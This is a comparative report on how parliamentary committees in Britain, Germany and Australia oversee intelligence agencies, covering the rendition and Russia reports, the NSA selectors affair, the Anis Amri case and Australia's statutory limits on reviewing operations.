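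May's position had some merit. In most organisations the people in charge should answer for what junior staff did under pressure, and an officer facing prosecution has good reason to be careful about what he tells politicians. But the committee takes evidence in private, and the High Court had heard the MI5 officer known as Witness B in the Binyam Mohamed case. These reasons also don't explain why the four remaining witnesses could not describe what they had done.

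The committee asked May to reconsider on 23 March 2017. It received no reply and ended the inquiry because it had decided that it could not produce a credible report on her terms. It might have learned a little more by hearing the four witnesses, but it would have risked repeating its mistake of 2007. Its 2018 report stated exactly where the evidence ended and who had blocked access to the rest.

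Some change followed the report. May invited the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the senior judge who oversees the agencies' use of intrusive powers, to propose improvements to the official guidance on detainees. The commissioner's office, IPCO (2018), welcomed the report, and the commissioner said the government's approach after 2001 had fallen "far below" the standard he found in his own inspections. In the government's full reply in November, May (2018) pointed to the lack of evidence that British personnel had directly carried out physical mistreatment.

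In July 2019 the government announced new guidance, which improved the rules for future cases, but ruled out another judge-led inquiry. On 18 July the committee's chair, Dominic Grieve, repeated in the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Statement in relation to Detention and Rendition* (2019) that the government had denied the committee access to the officers involved. Nobody had taken over the committee's unanswered questions about past cases.

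### Sixteen months for the Russia report

The committee finished its report on the threat from Russia in March 2019 and published it on 21 July 2020. The delay had three parts:

1. From March to October 2019, the committee and the agencies checked the facts and negotiated redactions.
2. On 17 October the committee sent the report to Boris Johnson, by then Prime Minister. He cleared it on 13 December, eight weeks later and the day after a general election.
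3. From December until July 2020 there was no committee to publish it. The old one had ceased to exist when Parliament dissolved in November, and the government was slow to form a new one.

Johnson's eight weeks were the shortest part of the delay but did the most damage. By convention the committee asks for a reply within ten calendar days, as the Intelligence and Security Committee (2025) did when it sent a later report, on Iran, to the Prime Minister. A reply on that timetable would have let the committee publish before the election. Ministers said in 2019 that the final check usually took about six weeks. Even if that is right, Johnson knew that Parliament was about to dissolve, and the report had already been through months of security checks. Because no statute set a deadline, he could keep the report from voters without refusing to publish it.

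The committee had also asked whether Russia had tried to influence the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. MI5's first written answer was six lines long. The committee concluded that the government had not properly looked for evidence of interference, and it recommended that the agencies assess the possible interference and publish a summary. The government declined on the day the report came out. It replied that it had seen no evidence of successful interference, which did not address the committee's criticism that it had not properly looked for any.

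The report had more effect on legislation. It called for a register of people working on behalf of foreign states, and the National Security Act 2023 created one. The Intelligence and Security Committee still thinks the scheme is too narrow and complicated, and has urged ministers to decide whether the stricter tier should apply to China.

Delays have continued under later governments. The committee's report on intelligence partnerships with other countries came out more than two years after the committee finished taking evidence. The committee completed its Iran report in November 2023, but the checks were still unfinished when the 2024 election was called, and the report went to the Prime Minister only in March 2025. Elections have now disrupted the Syria, Russia and Iran reports in turn. All members lose their committee seats when Parliament is dissolved, so a slow government can push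 a finished report into the next parliament, whether or not it intends to.

### Changing surveillance law

The committee's biggest success followed the 2013 leak by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, of documents about mass surveillance by American and British agencies. The ISC reviewed the British laws, and its March 2015 report, *Privacy and Security*, recommended replacing a confusing collection of powers with a new Act that would set out what intrusive methods the agencies could use, for what purposes and with whose permission. Parliament passed the Investigatory Powers Act the following year. The ISC describes the Act as "partly" a result of its report, which is fair, since two other reviews in 2015 also called for a new law.

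The committee's influence on the Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 is easier to trace. One part of the bill concerned the "triple lock", which protects members of parliament and other legislators from improper surveillance. Before an agency can intercept a legislator's communications or hack a device to obtain them, it needs approval from a Secretary of State, a judge serving as a Judicial Commissioner, and the Prime Minister.

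The weakness of this system is that it depends on one person, the Prime Minister. In November 2023 the agencies told the committee that Prime Ministers had sometimes been unavailable because of illness or foreign travel. The government's bill would therefore have let the Prime Minister nominate any Secretary of State to take urgent decisions when the Prime Minister was "unavailable". Under that wording, an education secretary with no experience of surveillance could have approved the interception of an opposition MP's calls because the Prime Minister was busy abroad.

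The committee agreed that there should be a deputy but wanted the power confined to exceptional cases. It proposed three changes, with different results:

- *When a deputy may act.* The government accepted the committee's case. A deputy may decide only when the Prime Minister is "unable" to, through incapacity or lack of access to secure communications.
- *Who may be a deputy.* The committee wanted only the few Secretaries of State who already authorise such warrants. The government agreed to a maximum of five, each with the "necessary operational awareness".
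- *What happens afterwards.* The committee wanted the Prime Minister to review each warrant that a deputy had approved. The government promised only that a code of practice would require someone to notify the Prime Minister.

The last concession is the weakest, because notifying a Prime Minister does not oblige them to reconsider anything, and a government can revise a code of practice more easily than an Act. The committee had argued that safeguards this important belonged in the Act, citing ministers' unkept promises to update the MOU. It still said it was content with the final balance, and the draft codes of March 2025 did contain what ministers had promised.

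The committee had mixed results on the rest of the bill. The government wanted to restore the power of various public bodies to demand communications data, the records of who contacted whom, when and where, but could not give the committee a full list of those bodies. After members intervened several times, it limited the power to named categories and required regulations to add more. The committee also asked to see an annual report on the agencies' use of large datasets in which people supposedly have little expectation of privacy. It suggested that an existing report be copied to it and to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner. The government rejected this and created a separate report for the committee alone, which was less detailed and added to the agencies' work.

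The committee won another significant change during the passage of the National Security Act 2023. Ministers had proposed to exempt the intelligence services and armed forces automatically from the offence of encouraging or assisting crimes abroad, where their work required it. The committee preferred a narrower legal defence, and the government accepted it. The committee did not secure reform of the Official Secrets Act 1989, and the government rejected an amendment the committee supported that would have made political parties do more to identify foreign donations.

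The committee has more bargaining power over a bill than in an inquiry. A government needs a majority in both Houses to pass legislation, and the committee has members in both. They can table amendments, and other legislators have reason to listen because the members have heard secret evidence about why the agencies want a power. In an inquiry, the government needs nothing from the committee except perhaps a favourable report.

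### Ten years without a meeting

For its first twenty years the committee met the Prime Minister annually to discuss its work and raise complaints. According to the ISC, the last of these meetings took place in December 2014. That evidently excludes some conversations, since its Syria report mentions discussing that inquiry with Cameron on 2 November 2015. May, Johnson, Liz Truss and Rishi Sunak all left office without meeting the committee.

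This mattered because many of the committee's problems end up with the Prime Minister. When officials blocked the rendition witnesses, the committee could only write to May, and she did not answer its last letter. A meeting would not have forced her to give way, but it would have made it harder for her not to respond.

In 2024, while Labour was in opposition, Dan Jarvis said it was reasonable to expect the prime minister to meet the committee once a year. He became security minister after Labour won the election. When Lord Beamish was elected chair of the committee in December 2024, Prime Minister Keir Starmer wrote to him the same day and offered a meeting. It took place in July 2025, as part of a declared reset of relations.

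The reset has moved slowly since then. In April 2026, as Parallel Parliament records, the review of the MOU was still unfinished.

### Who had the last word on the Mandelson papers?

In February 2026 the Commons gave the committee a power that the 2013 Act had withheld. This followed a political scandal over Lord Mandelson, whom Starmer had appointed ambassador to Washington and dismissed in September 2025. On 4 February the Commons passed a motion for a Humble Address, a formal message to the monarch that the House can use to demand government papers. The motion covered documents about Mandelson, including those on his vetting and appointment, but papers whose release would harm national security or international relations were to go to the ISC instead.

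Officials met the committee six days later to explain how this would work. The Intelligence and Security Committee (2026) reported that day that the government would first agree with the Metropolitan Police on how to avoid damaging a criminal investigation. It would then decide which documents the motion covered, and finally which of those it thought too sensitive to release. Only these sensitive documents would go to the committee, which would decide whether they had to stay secret.

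The motion did not specify what would happen if the two sides disagreed. The Prime Minister can insist on redactions in an ordinary ISC report, but the committee argued that the Commons had intended a different arrangement in this case, and it won the argument after a second meeting. On 26 February the Intelligence and Security Committee (2026) announced that officials had confirmed in writing that the committee alone would decide and that nobody in government could overrule it.

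The Intelligence and Security Committee (2026) first used this power on 5 March, when it considered one document and upheld the single redaction that the government had proposed. The government published a first batch of papers on 11 March and a second on 1 June. Between those dates, MPs were still arguing over what the committee would see from the vetting process. In his speech *CABINET OFFICE*, the committee's former chair Sir Julian Lewis (2026) dismissed the worry that sensitive vetting data might become public, saying the committee had not had a leak in more than thirty years.

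The process was still unfinished at the start of December 2026. On 5 November, Little, the Cabinet Office's most senior official, had told Beamish that the police now agreed to the release of some further documents (Little, 2026). She expected the government to refer any sensitive passages to the committee and then lay the documents before Parliament by the Christmas recess. The police still wanted other documents held back.

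The episode undermines the claim that only a Prime Minister can safely make the final decision on what national security requires. But the government still chose which papers fell within the motion, and the committee could rule only on those it received. The power also covers only one set of documents. The committee's own reports remain under the old rule unless Parliament changes the Act.

### Form or substance?

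The harshest recent judgement comes from Andrew Tyrie, a former Conservative MP who has campaigned for two decades to uncover Britain's part in rendition. In *Watching the Watchers*, a report that University College London's Constitution Unit published in June 2026, he concluded that the committee offers the form of oversight more than the substance. The accompanying release, the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Extraordinary Rendition's *Give Parliament's security watchdog teeth* (2026), blamed this on restrictions that successive governments had imposed, which it said had blocked all efforts to get to the truth about rendition.

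The committee is not purely decorative. Much of what the public knows about the scale of British involvement comes from its 2018 report, and the committee also narrowed the triple lock. Its evidence of its own influence is strongest on legislation, where anyone can compare the first draft of a bill with the final Act.

Tyrie's argument is stronger on investigations. In the Syria and rendition cases, the committee obtained many documents but met a refusal when it tried to establish who had decided what, and why. The Institute for Government, a think tank, describes the committee's access to secret information as unparalleled but notes that the committee relies on the government to supply it. The committee itself wrote in its latest annual report that gaps in its remit and problems with staff and governance had at times left it unable to perform its statutory functions.

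Governments have serious reasons for secrecy, but these don't fit the most damaging refusals very well. Cameron was right that agents and analysts should not be preparing files for politicians while they are trying to stop an attack. The committee also accepts that publishing each agency's budget would help hostile states work out its strengths. But the April 2015 submission on Khan already existed, and sending a copy would have taken almost no one away from frontline work. The events the MI6 officers would have described were more than a decade old. In both cases the committee was asking to see or hear the evidence in private, under the same security rules that already governed the thousands of secret documents it held.

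## What can Germany's Control Panel demand, and what has it found or missed?

Germany's Control Panel has a legal right to much of what British governments refused to give the ISC. It can ask about ongoing operations, demand original files, enter any office of the three federal services and question their officers, whatever their rank. It does not need the Chancellor's consent. But these powers only help if the panel knows what to ask for. For years the foreign intelligence service, the BND, targeted European governments with search terms it ran for the Americans, and the panel did not ask about them because it did not know they existed.

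### What the law gives the panel

Article 45d of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, requires the Bundestag to appoint a panel (the *Parlamentarisches Kontrollgremium*) to oversee the federation's intelligence activities, and leaves the details to a federal law. An ordinary majority can therefore change most of the panel's powers by amending that law, the Control Panel Act (Kontrollgremiumgesetz, or PKGrG).

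Under section 1 of the Act (lexmea, *Kontrollgremiumgesetz*), the panel oversees the federal government with regard to the work of the BND, the domestic service BfV and the military service MAD. Formally, it oversees ministers rather than agencies, but both attend its meetings. According to the panel's activity report for October 2023 to February 2025, *Bericht über die Kontrolltätigkeit* (Parlamentarisches Kontrollgremium, 2025), the minister in charge of the Chancellery, who is responsible for the BND, attends with senior officials from the interior and defence ministries and the heads of the three services.

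Section 4 requires the government to report "comprehensively" on the services' general activity and on events of particular importance, without waiting to be asked. The panel takes "comprehensively" to mean that it should get as complete a picture as possible, including the results of the services' work as well as their procedures.

Since 2016 the section has given three examples of important events: major changes in the security situation, internal matters that seriously affect a service's work, and incidents that are already the subject of political debate or public reporting. The last example obliges the government to tell members about things they can already read in the newspaper, but it also entitles them to the details.

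Section 5 allows the panel to demand files, in the original if necessary, and data from the services' computer systems. It can enter all the services' premises at any time. It can also question staff or ask them for written answers, and they must answer fully and truthfully. The government must comply without delay.

In the earlier example of an internal review of a failed attempt to recruit a foreign official, the ISC could not insist on seeing the review without the Prime Minister's agreement or request. The Control Panel could ask the BND for the review the day after the attempt failed, and then ask to speak to the officer who had made the attempt. The government would have to hand over the review or justify a refusal under section 6.

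### When the government may refuse

The government may refuse the panel information on three grounds:

- *Access to intelligence.* Compelling reasons may require secrecy to protect the means by which a service gets its information. The name of an informant in a terrorist group is the obvious example.
- *Personal rights.* A file may contain private details about people outside the government.
- *The core of executive responsibility.* This covers the process by which the government makes up its mind, including discussions between ministries.

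The last ground could have covered a German counterpart of the April 2015 submission on Reyaad Khan, which the British government withheld from the ISC. But the Federal Constitutional Court has treated this protection as strongest while ministers are still deliberating and weaker once they have decided. A panel would therefore have had a better case for seeing the submission a year after the strike on Khan than the day before it.

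When the government refuses, the responsible minister (for the BND, the head of the Chancellery) must give the panel reasons. The panel recorded that the government had used these grounds for refusal in "a few individual cases" between October 2023 and February 2025, but did not describe the cases. Unlike British ministers, German ministers have no general power to withhold something because they think national security requires it. But "access to intelligence" is fairly broad and could cover many of the same documents.

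German law restricts the panel's access to information from foreign services more than British law restricts its committee's. The government's duty to inform the panel covers only material that the German services have the right to pass on. If a report came from the CIA, the government must, at the panel's request, take suitable steps to get permission to share it. If the CIA refuses, the duty does not apply, whereas in Britain a minister could still let the committee see the report.

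This limit affects what the panel learns about foreign cooperation. The panel wrote in its activity report that the government usually briefed it on such cooperation without naming the partner services. In some cases the government could not give any details because the foreign service had not consented.

### Who can make the panel act?

Most of these powers belong to the panel as a whole, so an opposition member who suspects something has to persuade colleagues from the governing parties. The Act and the panel's rules set different thresholds for different steps. The "Permanent Commissioner" in the table is an official who investigates on the panel's behalf.

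| Step | Who must agree |
|---|---|
| Calling an extra meeting for urgent reasons | Any one member |
| Demanding files, visiting an office or giving the Permanent Commissioner an assignment | A majority |
| Publishing an assessment of a particular matter | Two-thirds of the members present |
| Commissioning an outside expert | Two-thirds of all members, after hearing the government |
| Taking the government to the Federal Constitutional Court | Two-thirds of all members |

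The present panel will find the last two steps difficult because only six of its nine seats are filled. The previous panel calculated majorities from all thirteen of its seats, even when some were empty. If the current members do the same, they will need six votes, so any one of them could block a court case.

Publishing an assessment is easier, since it takes only four of the panel's six votes. Table.Media's *Intelligence service reform* (2026) described Konstantin von Notz, a Green, as representing the opposition on the panel. The AfD and the Left have no seats, so the other five members presumably come from the governing parties, and von Notz would need three of them to publish a critical assessment. Once the panel agrees to publish, any member may add a dissenting assessment.

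Without such a vote, members may not tell anyone, including other members of the Bundestag, what they have learned in the panel's meetings. The panel has nevertheless complained that material from classified papers and its own secret discussions again appeared in the media in some cases, and it reported each incident to the president of the Bundestag. By Sir Julian Lewis's account, the British committee has a better record. The German report does not identify the source of the leaks, and officials from several ministries and agencies also attend the meetings, so panel members may not have been the source. Still, leaks give a government an argument for telling the panel less.

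The Federal Constitutional Court can settle disputes between the panel and the government under section 14 of the Act, but others brought the court's leading cases on what parliament may learn about intelligence. In 2022, for example, it upheld a complaint by Konstantin Kuhle, a member of the Bundestag for the liberal FDP, after the government refused to tell him how many BfV employees worked abroad. The court held that the government could not refuse to answer him merely because the Control Panel existed.

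### What can an intelligence officer report?

A German intelligence officer who discovers wrongdoing has a clearer path to parliament than a British one. Section 8 lets staff of the three services approach the panel about official matters and abuses inside their service without going through their superiors. They may not use this route for their own grievances or those of colleagues. The service may not punish them for using it, and the panel may give their names to the government only if this is necessary to establish the facts.

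In the seventeen months to February 2025 the panel received only three staff submissions, two apparently from BfV employees and one from a BND employee, all anonymous. The panel asked the government to comment on each one and then discussed them. This is fair, but the government then learns that someone has complained, and in a small unit it may be easy to guess who. The panel also received 27 complaints from citizens about the services' conduct towards them, and found that most gave it no reason to act.

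Such tips matter because the panel has few other ways to discover a problem that the government has not mentioned. In a 2020 proposal to the Bundestag, the FDP, then in opposition, called this the fundamental defect of the system. The party argued that the panel relied mainly on tips from the services or the media to learn of a problem, and then on the government for information about it. The duty to report important events does not solve this, because the government initially decides which events are important. Even in its favourable verdict in 2025, the panel said that the government had kept it properly informed about matters that were relevant "from its point of view".

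### The American search terms

Edward Snowden's documents severely tested the system from June 2013, because they also showed that the BND was a partner of the US National Security Agency (NSA). On 12 August Ronald Pofalla, then head of the Chancellery, told reporters after a Control Panel meeting that the accusation of blanket surveillance in Germany was off the table. He relied on written assurances from the American and British services. The panel had questioned the government, which had passed the questions on to the agencies under suspicion.

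Other news soon undid that reassurance, above all the report in October that the Americans had tapped Angela Merkel's mobile phone. In March 2014 the Bundestag set up a committee of inquiry into what foreign services had done in Germany and what German agencies had known about it. Such a committee is temporary. Like a court, it can summon witnesses, who risk prosecution if they lie, and it hears much of their evidence in public. A quarter of its members can also force it to take particular evidence. The NSA inquiry had eight members, so its two opposition members could use this power together.

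The inquiry's most important discovery concerned "selectors", the search terms an intelligence service uses to pick out the communications it wants from a large stream of data. A selector may be a phone number, an email address or a code that identifies a device. One person can have dozens of them, especially if the service enters the same address in several spellings and formats.

At Bad Aibling in Bavaria the BND intercepted satellite communications, many of them from crisis regions such as Afghanistan, and under an agreement of 2002 it shared the work with the NSA. The arrangement worked as follows:

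1. The NSA supplied lists of selectors, which the BND's computers fetched automatically.
2. The BND filtered out those that belonged to Germans, whose communications the constitution protects, or that went against German interests.
3. It entered the remaining selectors into its collection systems.
4. It passed the matching communications on to the NSA.

The filtering was the weak point, because a computer can easily recognise a phone number with the German country code or an email address ending in ".de" but cannot tell from a Gmail address that the user is a French diplomat. The lists contained millions of selectors, and BND staff got no explanation of whom the internet selectors targeted or why the NSA was interested.

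In August 2013, the month of Pofalla's announcement, a BND employee checked the American selectors and found thousands aimed at European government offices. Staff stopped using them. The inquiry heard evidence that neither the BND's president nor the Chancellery learned of this until March 2015. By then the opposition members of the inquiry had demanded evidence on the selectors, and the BND had searched again. Its list of American selectors rejected over the years came to about 40,000.

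The panel's members learned about them in late April 2015, within days of *Der Spiegel* publishing the story. By then, the joint work at Bad Aibling had been running for about ten years, and the BND employee's search had taken place twenty months earlier.

If the evidence to the inquiry is accurate, the government did not know about the selectors in 2013 either, so ministers probably did not lie to the panel about them. That makes the affair more worrying for the system's design, because the panel oversees the services through the government. When a service does not tell its own ministry about something, the duty in section 4 gives the panel no information about it.

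The Americans had not agreed to the list's release, and the German government would show it only to Kurt Graulich, a retired judge it had appointed to examine it. In October 2015 Graulich reported that the NSA had broken its agreement with Germany by targeting European governments. Opposition members sued to see the list themselves, but the Federal Constitutional Court ruled against them in October 2016. The court accepted that the inquiry had a right to evidence, but gave more weight to the government's interest in continued cooperation with foreign intelligence services.

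The inquiry ended in June 2017 with its members divided. The coalition majority criticised the BND's organisation and supervision but found no proof of mass surveillance of Germans. The opposition accused the service of systematically breaking the law.

### The BND's own targets

In October 2015 the panel learned that the BND had also used its own selectors against friendly governments. This reflects worse on the government, which had known about the practice for two years. The Chancellery had told the BND to stop spying on such targets after the news about Merkel's phone in October 2013. It is hard to see how the practice could not have counted as an event of particular importance then, since Merkel had just said publicly that spying among friends was unacceptable.

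Once the panel knew, it investigated quickly and well. A task force of members and staff went to the BND, read files and questioned employees. In July 2016, the panel published an assessment of about 3,300 targets connected with EU and NATO countries, including heads of government, ministers and EU institutions. It concluded that the BND had lacked adequate justification for targeting many of them.

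The two selector cases show the panel at its weakest and its strongest. It had held the same rights of access since 2009 and could have asked for the BND's target lists at any time after that, but nobody had given it a reason to. Its members were also busy politicians with a small staff, so they had little time to investigate without a lead.

### A full-time investigator

The Bundestag amended the Control Panel Act in autumn 2016, while the inquiry was still under way. The most important change was a new post, the Permanent Commissioner (Ständiger Bevollmächtigter). The president of the Bundestag appoints the commissioner for five years on the panel's proposal. Matthias Bartke has held the post since April 2022, so his term runs until April 2027.

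The Commissioner uses the panel's powers to demand files, visit offices and question staff. He also runs the panel's secretariat and prepares its meetings. He regularly attends meetings of the G10 Commission, which rules on interceptions, and of the trust panel for secret budgets. He could therefore notice, for instance, that a service is paying for a system nobody has mentioned to the Control Panel.

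His assignments are either *ad hoc* investigations of a particular incident or *structural* investigations of a whole area of a service's work, such as its use of a certain technique. A structural investigation can take place even if nobody suspects a problem. According to the Parlamentarisches Kontrollgremium, he normally assesses whether the service acted lawfully, whether its procedures are suitable, how it uses its resources, what it has achieved and what it could do better.

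Structural investigations are the best answer so far to the panel's main weakness. A routine examination of foreign cooperation in 2010 might well have turned up the American selectors, because an investigator would have asked how the lists were checked and found that many entries could not be checked. But the Commissioner works on the panel's instructions. He can decide how to carry out an assignment but cannot start one himself, so he cannot look into an area if the panel's majority does not want to.

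The 2016 reform also introduced annual public hearings. *Anhörung der Präsidenten der Nachrichtendienste des Bundes* (Stoltenberg, 2026) announced the latest one, at which the panel questioned Martin Jäger of the BND, Sinan Selen of the BfV and Martina Rosenberg of the MAD. Leisegang thought the hearing treated the effect of wider powers on civil rights as a minor point. Earlier hearings had a similar emphasis. The panel's account of those in October 2023 and October 2024 mentions the growing threat from Russia and the dangers of Islamism and right-wing extremism. These subjects mostly concern threats to Germany and only indirectly the conduct of its services.

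### The Anis Amri case

Within weeks, the new Commissioner received a first major assignment, the case of Anis Amri. On 19 December 2016 Amri, a Tunisian whose asylum claim had failed, drove a lorry into a Christmas market on Breitscheidplatz in Berlin. He killed twelve people and injured dozens; another victim died years later. Police and intelligence officials had known of Amri for more than a year and had discussed him several times at Germany's joint counter-terrorism centre.

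In January 2017 the panel set up a task force under the Commissioner to find out what the federal services had known. In the assessment it published that spring, the panel found that several authorities had misjudged Amri. They had watched him deal in drugs and concluded that he was drifting away from terrorism into ordinary crime. The panel also found that the authorities could have detained him before the attack, a point its chair at the time, Clemens Binninger, stressed in public.

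The panel worked quickly and told the public something useful and embarrassing to the state. But it could not cover the whole case, because it oversees only the three federal intelligence services. Police forces, prosecutors and immigration offices, several of them run by the federal states, made many of the crucial decisions.

Hans-Georg Maaßen, who headed the BfV at the time, had described Amri as purely a police case, but in 2018 journalists reported that the BfV had had an informant in the circle around the Berlin mosque Amri attended. A Bundestag committee of inquiry, set up that March, tried to question the officer who had handled the informant. The government refused to allow this, and in December 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the refusal because the testimony could have endangered the source and made it harder to recruit others.

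As in the selectors affair, a committee of inquiry investigated further than the panel had, and then met a refusal that the court upheld. The panel was faster, publishing its findings within about five months of the attack, whereas the inquiry took more than three years.

### Has the panel improved since 2016?

In its latest activity report, the Control Panel (Parlamentarisches Kontrollgremium) said the government had met its legal duties on briefings, files, interviews and access to premises, and had generally informed it promptly. But the panel complained that the government had at first handed over some files with extensive redactions, and had removed most of the redactions only after repeated requests. It also said the government had been slow to share information about matters that prosecutors were investigating.

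The Act lets the government withhold material on three grounds, but the government restored most of the redacted passages when the panel insisted, so those redactions can hardly have been necessary. A less persistent panel would have worked from incomplete files. Its members knew what to ask for because they could see where text had been blacked out, which they could not have done with the selectors.

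According to the report, the panel met every week the Bundestag sat, although the Act requires only one meeting a quarter. It held 25 secret meetings and two public hearings (the summary gives the total as 34 and does not explain the difference). Members visited the services' offices in Potsdam, Pullach and Cologne. The panel discussed the sabotage of the Nord Stream gas pipelines several times, as well as the case of Carsten L., a BND employee accused of passing secrets to Russia. It also followed the BND's revision of its agreements with foreign services, which a change in the law required.

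Over the same period the panel gave the Commissioner five new structural investigations and two *ad hoc* ones. He completed one of the *ad hoc* investigations and seven left over from earlier. This is much more systematic work than the panel could do in 2013.

Outsiders cannot tell whether the seven completed investigations uncovered illegal practices or only minor problems such as poor filing. The summary refers readers to a list of topics in the chapter on the Commissioner, but that chapter contains only numbers. The panel's one public assessment in those seventeen months, in March 2024, was a warning about Russian influence in Germany, whereas its assessments of 2016 and 2017 concerned failures by German authorities.

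Critics who say the panel learns of scandals from the press are therefore right about the cases that made the system notorious, but those cases predate the Commissioner. The panel's favourable view of its position since then deserves some weight, because its members see the files. But although the panel can report that it received what it asked for, it cannot vouch for what it never heard about. In the summer of 2014, it could have sincerely written that it knew of no major BND operation against European governments. Von Notz, who signed the report as chair, also belonged to a governing party throughout the period.

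A fairer test would be whether the Commissioner has found a serious problem before a journalist or whistleblower did. He may have. The secrecy rules let the panel publish an assessment of such a case by a two-thirds vote, and doing so would be its most convincing reply to critics.

### What the 2026 reform changes

The intelligence law reform that the Bundestag passed in November 2026 gives the panel much more to oversee but, according to the government, no new oversight powers. The federal government's summary of the cabinet's bill, *Intelligence services legislation to be reformed*, says democratic oversight "will remain guaranteed" because the reform does not affect the Control Panel Act. This is hard to reconcile with Nina Warken's statement in the Bundestag that the bill strengthened parliamentary control. She may have meant that the panel would benefit from stronger oversight elsewhere.

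Until now the services have mainly collected information, but the reform also allows them to act on it. According to beck-aktuell's *Nachrichtendienstreform beschlossen* (2026), the BfV will be able to respond to particularly serious threats by disabling weapons or explosives, blocking or diverting data during a cyberattack, deleting or falsifying data stored for an attack, and feeding false information to the people involved. Its officers may secretly enter homes under strict conditions and with prior approval. The BfV may also use AI to analyse data and search the internet for matching faces.

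The government's duty to report on the services' general activity presumably covers all of this without any change to section 4. It is less certain that the panel can judge these activities. An investigator can read the file that an interception leaves, but if a service has altered data on someone else's server, the investigator also needs to know what was there before and what else the change affected.

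The reform also affects the people who can tell the panel where to look. The government's bill moves the G10 Commission's work to the Independent Control Council, which includes judges and checks whether surveillance is lawful. Görlitz (2026) examined the July draft in *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts*, written for the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil-rights group that brings test cases. She objected that the federal data protection commissioner would lose nearly all responsibility for the services' core work, and that the council lacked the technical specialists to replace that office.

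Her objection matters for the panel because the panel can ask both bodies for information when it investigates. If the data protection commissioner no longer inspects the BfV's surveillance databases, that office will have little to report about them, and the panel will depend more heavily on a single legal overseer, the council. The panel has some influence over the council because it elected two of the council's quasi-judicial members and a vice-president in February 2025.

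The governing parties changed the bill shortly before the vote with an amendment of nearly 100 pages. In *An welchen Stellen Union und SPD die Geheimdienstreform ausbauen*, Leisegang and Biselli (2026) judged that the amendment increased oversight only slightly. For example, it added a check before the BND may enter private homes, but they expected this to have little effect. They also thought the law would soon reach the Federal Constitutional Court.

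One reason for the hurry is that the court had given the BND until the end of 2026 to improve its rules on intercepting communications between Germany and other countries, as beck-aktuell noted. In August the broadcaster DW reported that the new system should begin in early 2027. Unless the Bundestag has already amended it, at least section 1 of the Control Panel Act will then need updating, because it still preserves the rights of the G10 Commission, whose tasks the bill gives to another body.

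Reform of the MAD is being handled separately. A Bundestag committee called the recent rewrite of that service's statute a transitional solution and said the military threat had made it urgent. The committee said the long-term aim was common rules and uniform oversight for all three services.

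## Why does Australia's committee review laws but not operations?

With one narrow exception, Australia's PJCIS, unlike its German and British counterparts, may not review particular operations, even those that ended long ago. It spends most of its time on security laws. The main reason is that when the first committee met, a full-time official, the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security (IGIS), already had the job of checking what the agencies did.

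### An inspector first, a committee second

In 1984, during his second royal commission, Justice Hope recommended creating the post of inspector-general but advised against a parliamentary committee. As the PJCIS recounts, he thought the responsible minister, backed by the inspector-general, would be sufficiently accountable to parliament.

Bob Hawke's Labor government wanted the committee to review both laws and operations. In 1985, Hawke argued that both sides and both houses of parliament should take part in scrutiny "quite independent of the Executive" (quoted in Browne 2020, *AUST-INTEL Powers*, a paper for the Australia Institute think tank). The Liberal opposition promised to abolish the committee but left it in place after winning office in 1996, according to The Strategist's *Intelligence committee*.

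The early committee could examine only matters concerning ASIO that a minister or a house of parliament referred to it, and its mandate excluded operationally sensitive matters. It published only five reports in thirteen years (Swieringa, 2017).

The Intelligence Services Act 2001 still kept operations out of the committee's work. *A critical juncture* (Taylor, 2025), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), traces the committee's focus on reviewing laws to the same year. After the attacks of 11 September, parliament gave the committee a prominent role in reviewing counter-terrorism laws, and that role kept growing.

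### What section 29 allows and forbids

Section 29 of the Act lists what the committee may do and then what it may not. In the version that the Federal Register of Legislation (2026) published in January 2026, its functions were mainly these:

- to review the administration and spending of the same six agencies as in 2017, except that the Office of National Intelligence (ONI) had replaced the Office of National Assessments
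- to review any matter about those agencies that the responsible minister, the Attorney-General or either house refers to it
- to monitor the federal police's counter-terrorism work
- to carry out thirteen reviews of particular laws, most of them with a date attached.

The committee can ask a minister to refer a matter to it, but the minister can refuse. The committee can review administration and spending without a referral.

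The exclusions are longer and more precise. Among other things, the committee may not review:

- particular operations, whether past, present or planned
- the agencies' sources, operational methods and "other operational assistance"
- their priorities for gathering and assessing intelligence
- information from a foreign government that does not consent to its disclosure
- any aspect of their activities that does not affect an Australian person
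- the content and conclusions of assessments by ONI and the Defence Intelligence Organisation
- ONI's evaluations of other agencies' work
- individual complaints.

Suppose that ASIS, like the British and German services in the earlier examples, has written an internal review of a failed attempt to recruit a foreign official. The PJCIS could examine how much ASIS spends on training its officers, but it could not review the attempt. The foreign minister could not change that by referring the matter to the committee, because the exclusions apply to referred matters too.

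The ban on reviewing priorities also hampers the committee's work on spending. Members can see that an agency spent more on linguists this year, but they may not review the decision about which countries it should monitor.

Parliament has made one exception to the ban on looking at particular operations. The committee may review how ASIO and the federal police use "retained data", the records of customers' communications that telephone and internet companies must keep. But it may do so only to judge whether the data-retention scheme as a whole works, and it must rely on matters that certain official reports already cover.

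Taylor, a senior national-security official on leave from the government, writes that the agencies have briefed committee members on capabilities and operational context well beyond the committee's formal mandate. He thinks the agencies do this because the main parties have kept the committee's seats to themselves, a practice that independents and minor parties dispute. The briefings probably make the committee's reviews better informed. But the Act does not entitle members to them, so an agency can stop briefing a committee that becomes troublesome.

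### Summoning witnesses, and stopping them

The PJCIS has some powers that the British committee lacks. It can order a person to give evidence or produce documents, with at least five days' notice, and can take evidence on oath. A person who refuses can go to prison for six months. Knowingly giving false evidence carries up to two years, and threatening a witness up to five.

These powers are weakest against the agencies. The committee cannot summon an agency's staff or agents, or the inspector-general. It can summon the head of an agency, but only about a matter referred to it, and the head may nominate a staff member to give evidence instead. For other witnesses, the same schedule also allows a summons on matters the committee is "reviewing". The difference in wording suggests that the committee cannot compel an agency head to appear at its reviews of spending, which need no referral, and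 can only request a briefing.

The committee also may not require anyone to disclose "operationally sensitive information", or anything that might harm national security or foreign relations. The phrase covers sources, methods, particular operations and material that a foreign government has not agreed to make public. The committee could therefore summon a contractor who had worked on an ASIS operation, but the contractor would not have to describe it.

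Even if a witness is willing to talk, a minister who believes the evidence would reveal operationally sensitive information can issue a certificate, and the committee must then refuse to receive it. A certificate can stop most witnesses from appearing at all. It cannot stop an agency head from appearing, but it can rule out particular subjects. No court or tribunal may question the minister's decision.

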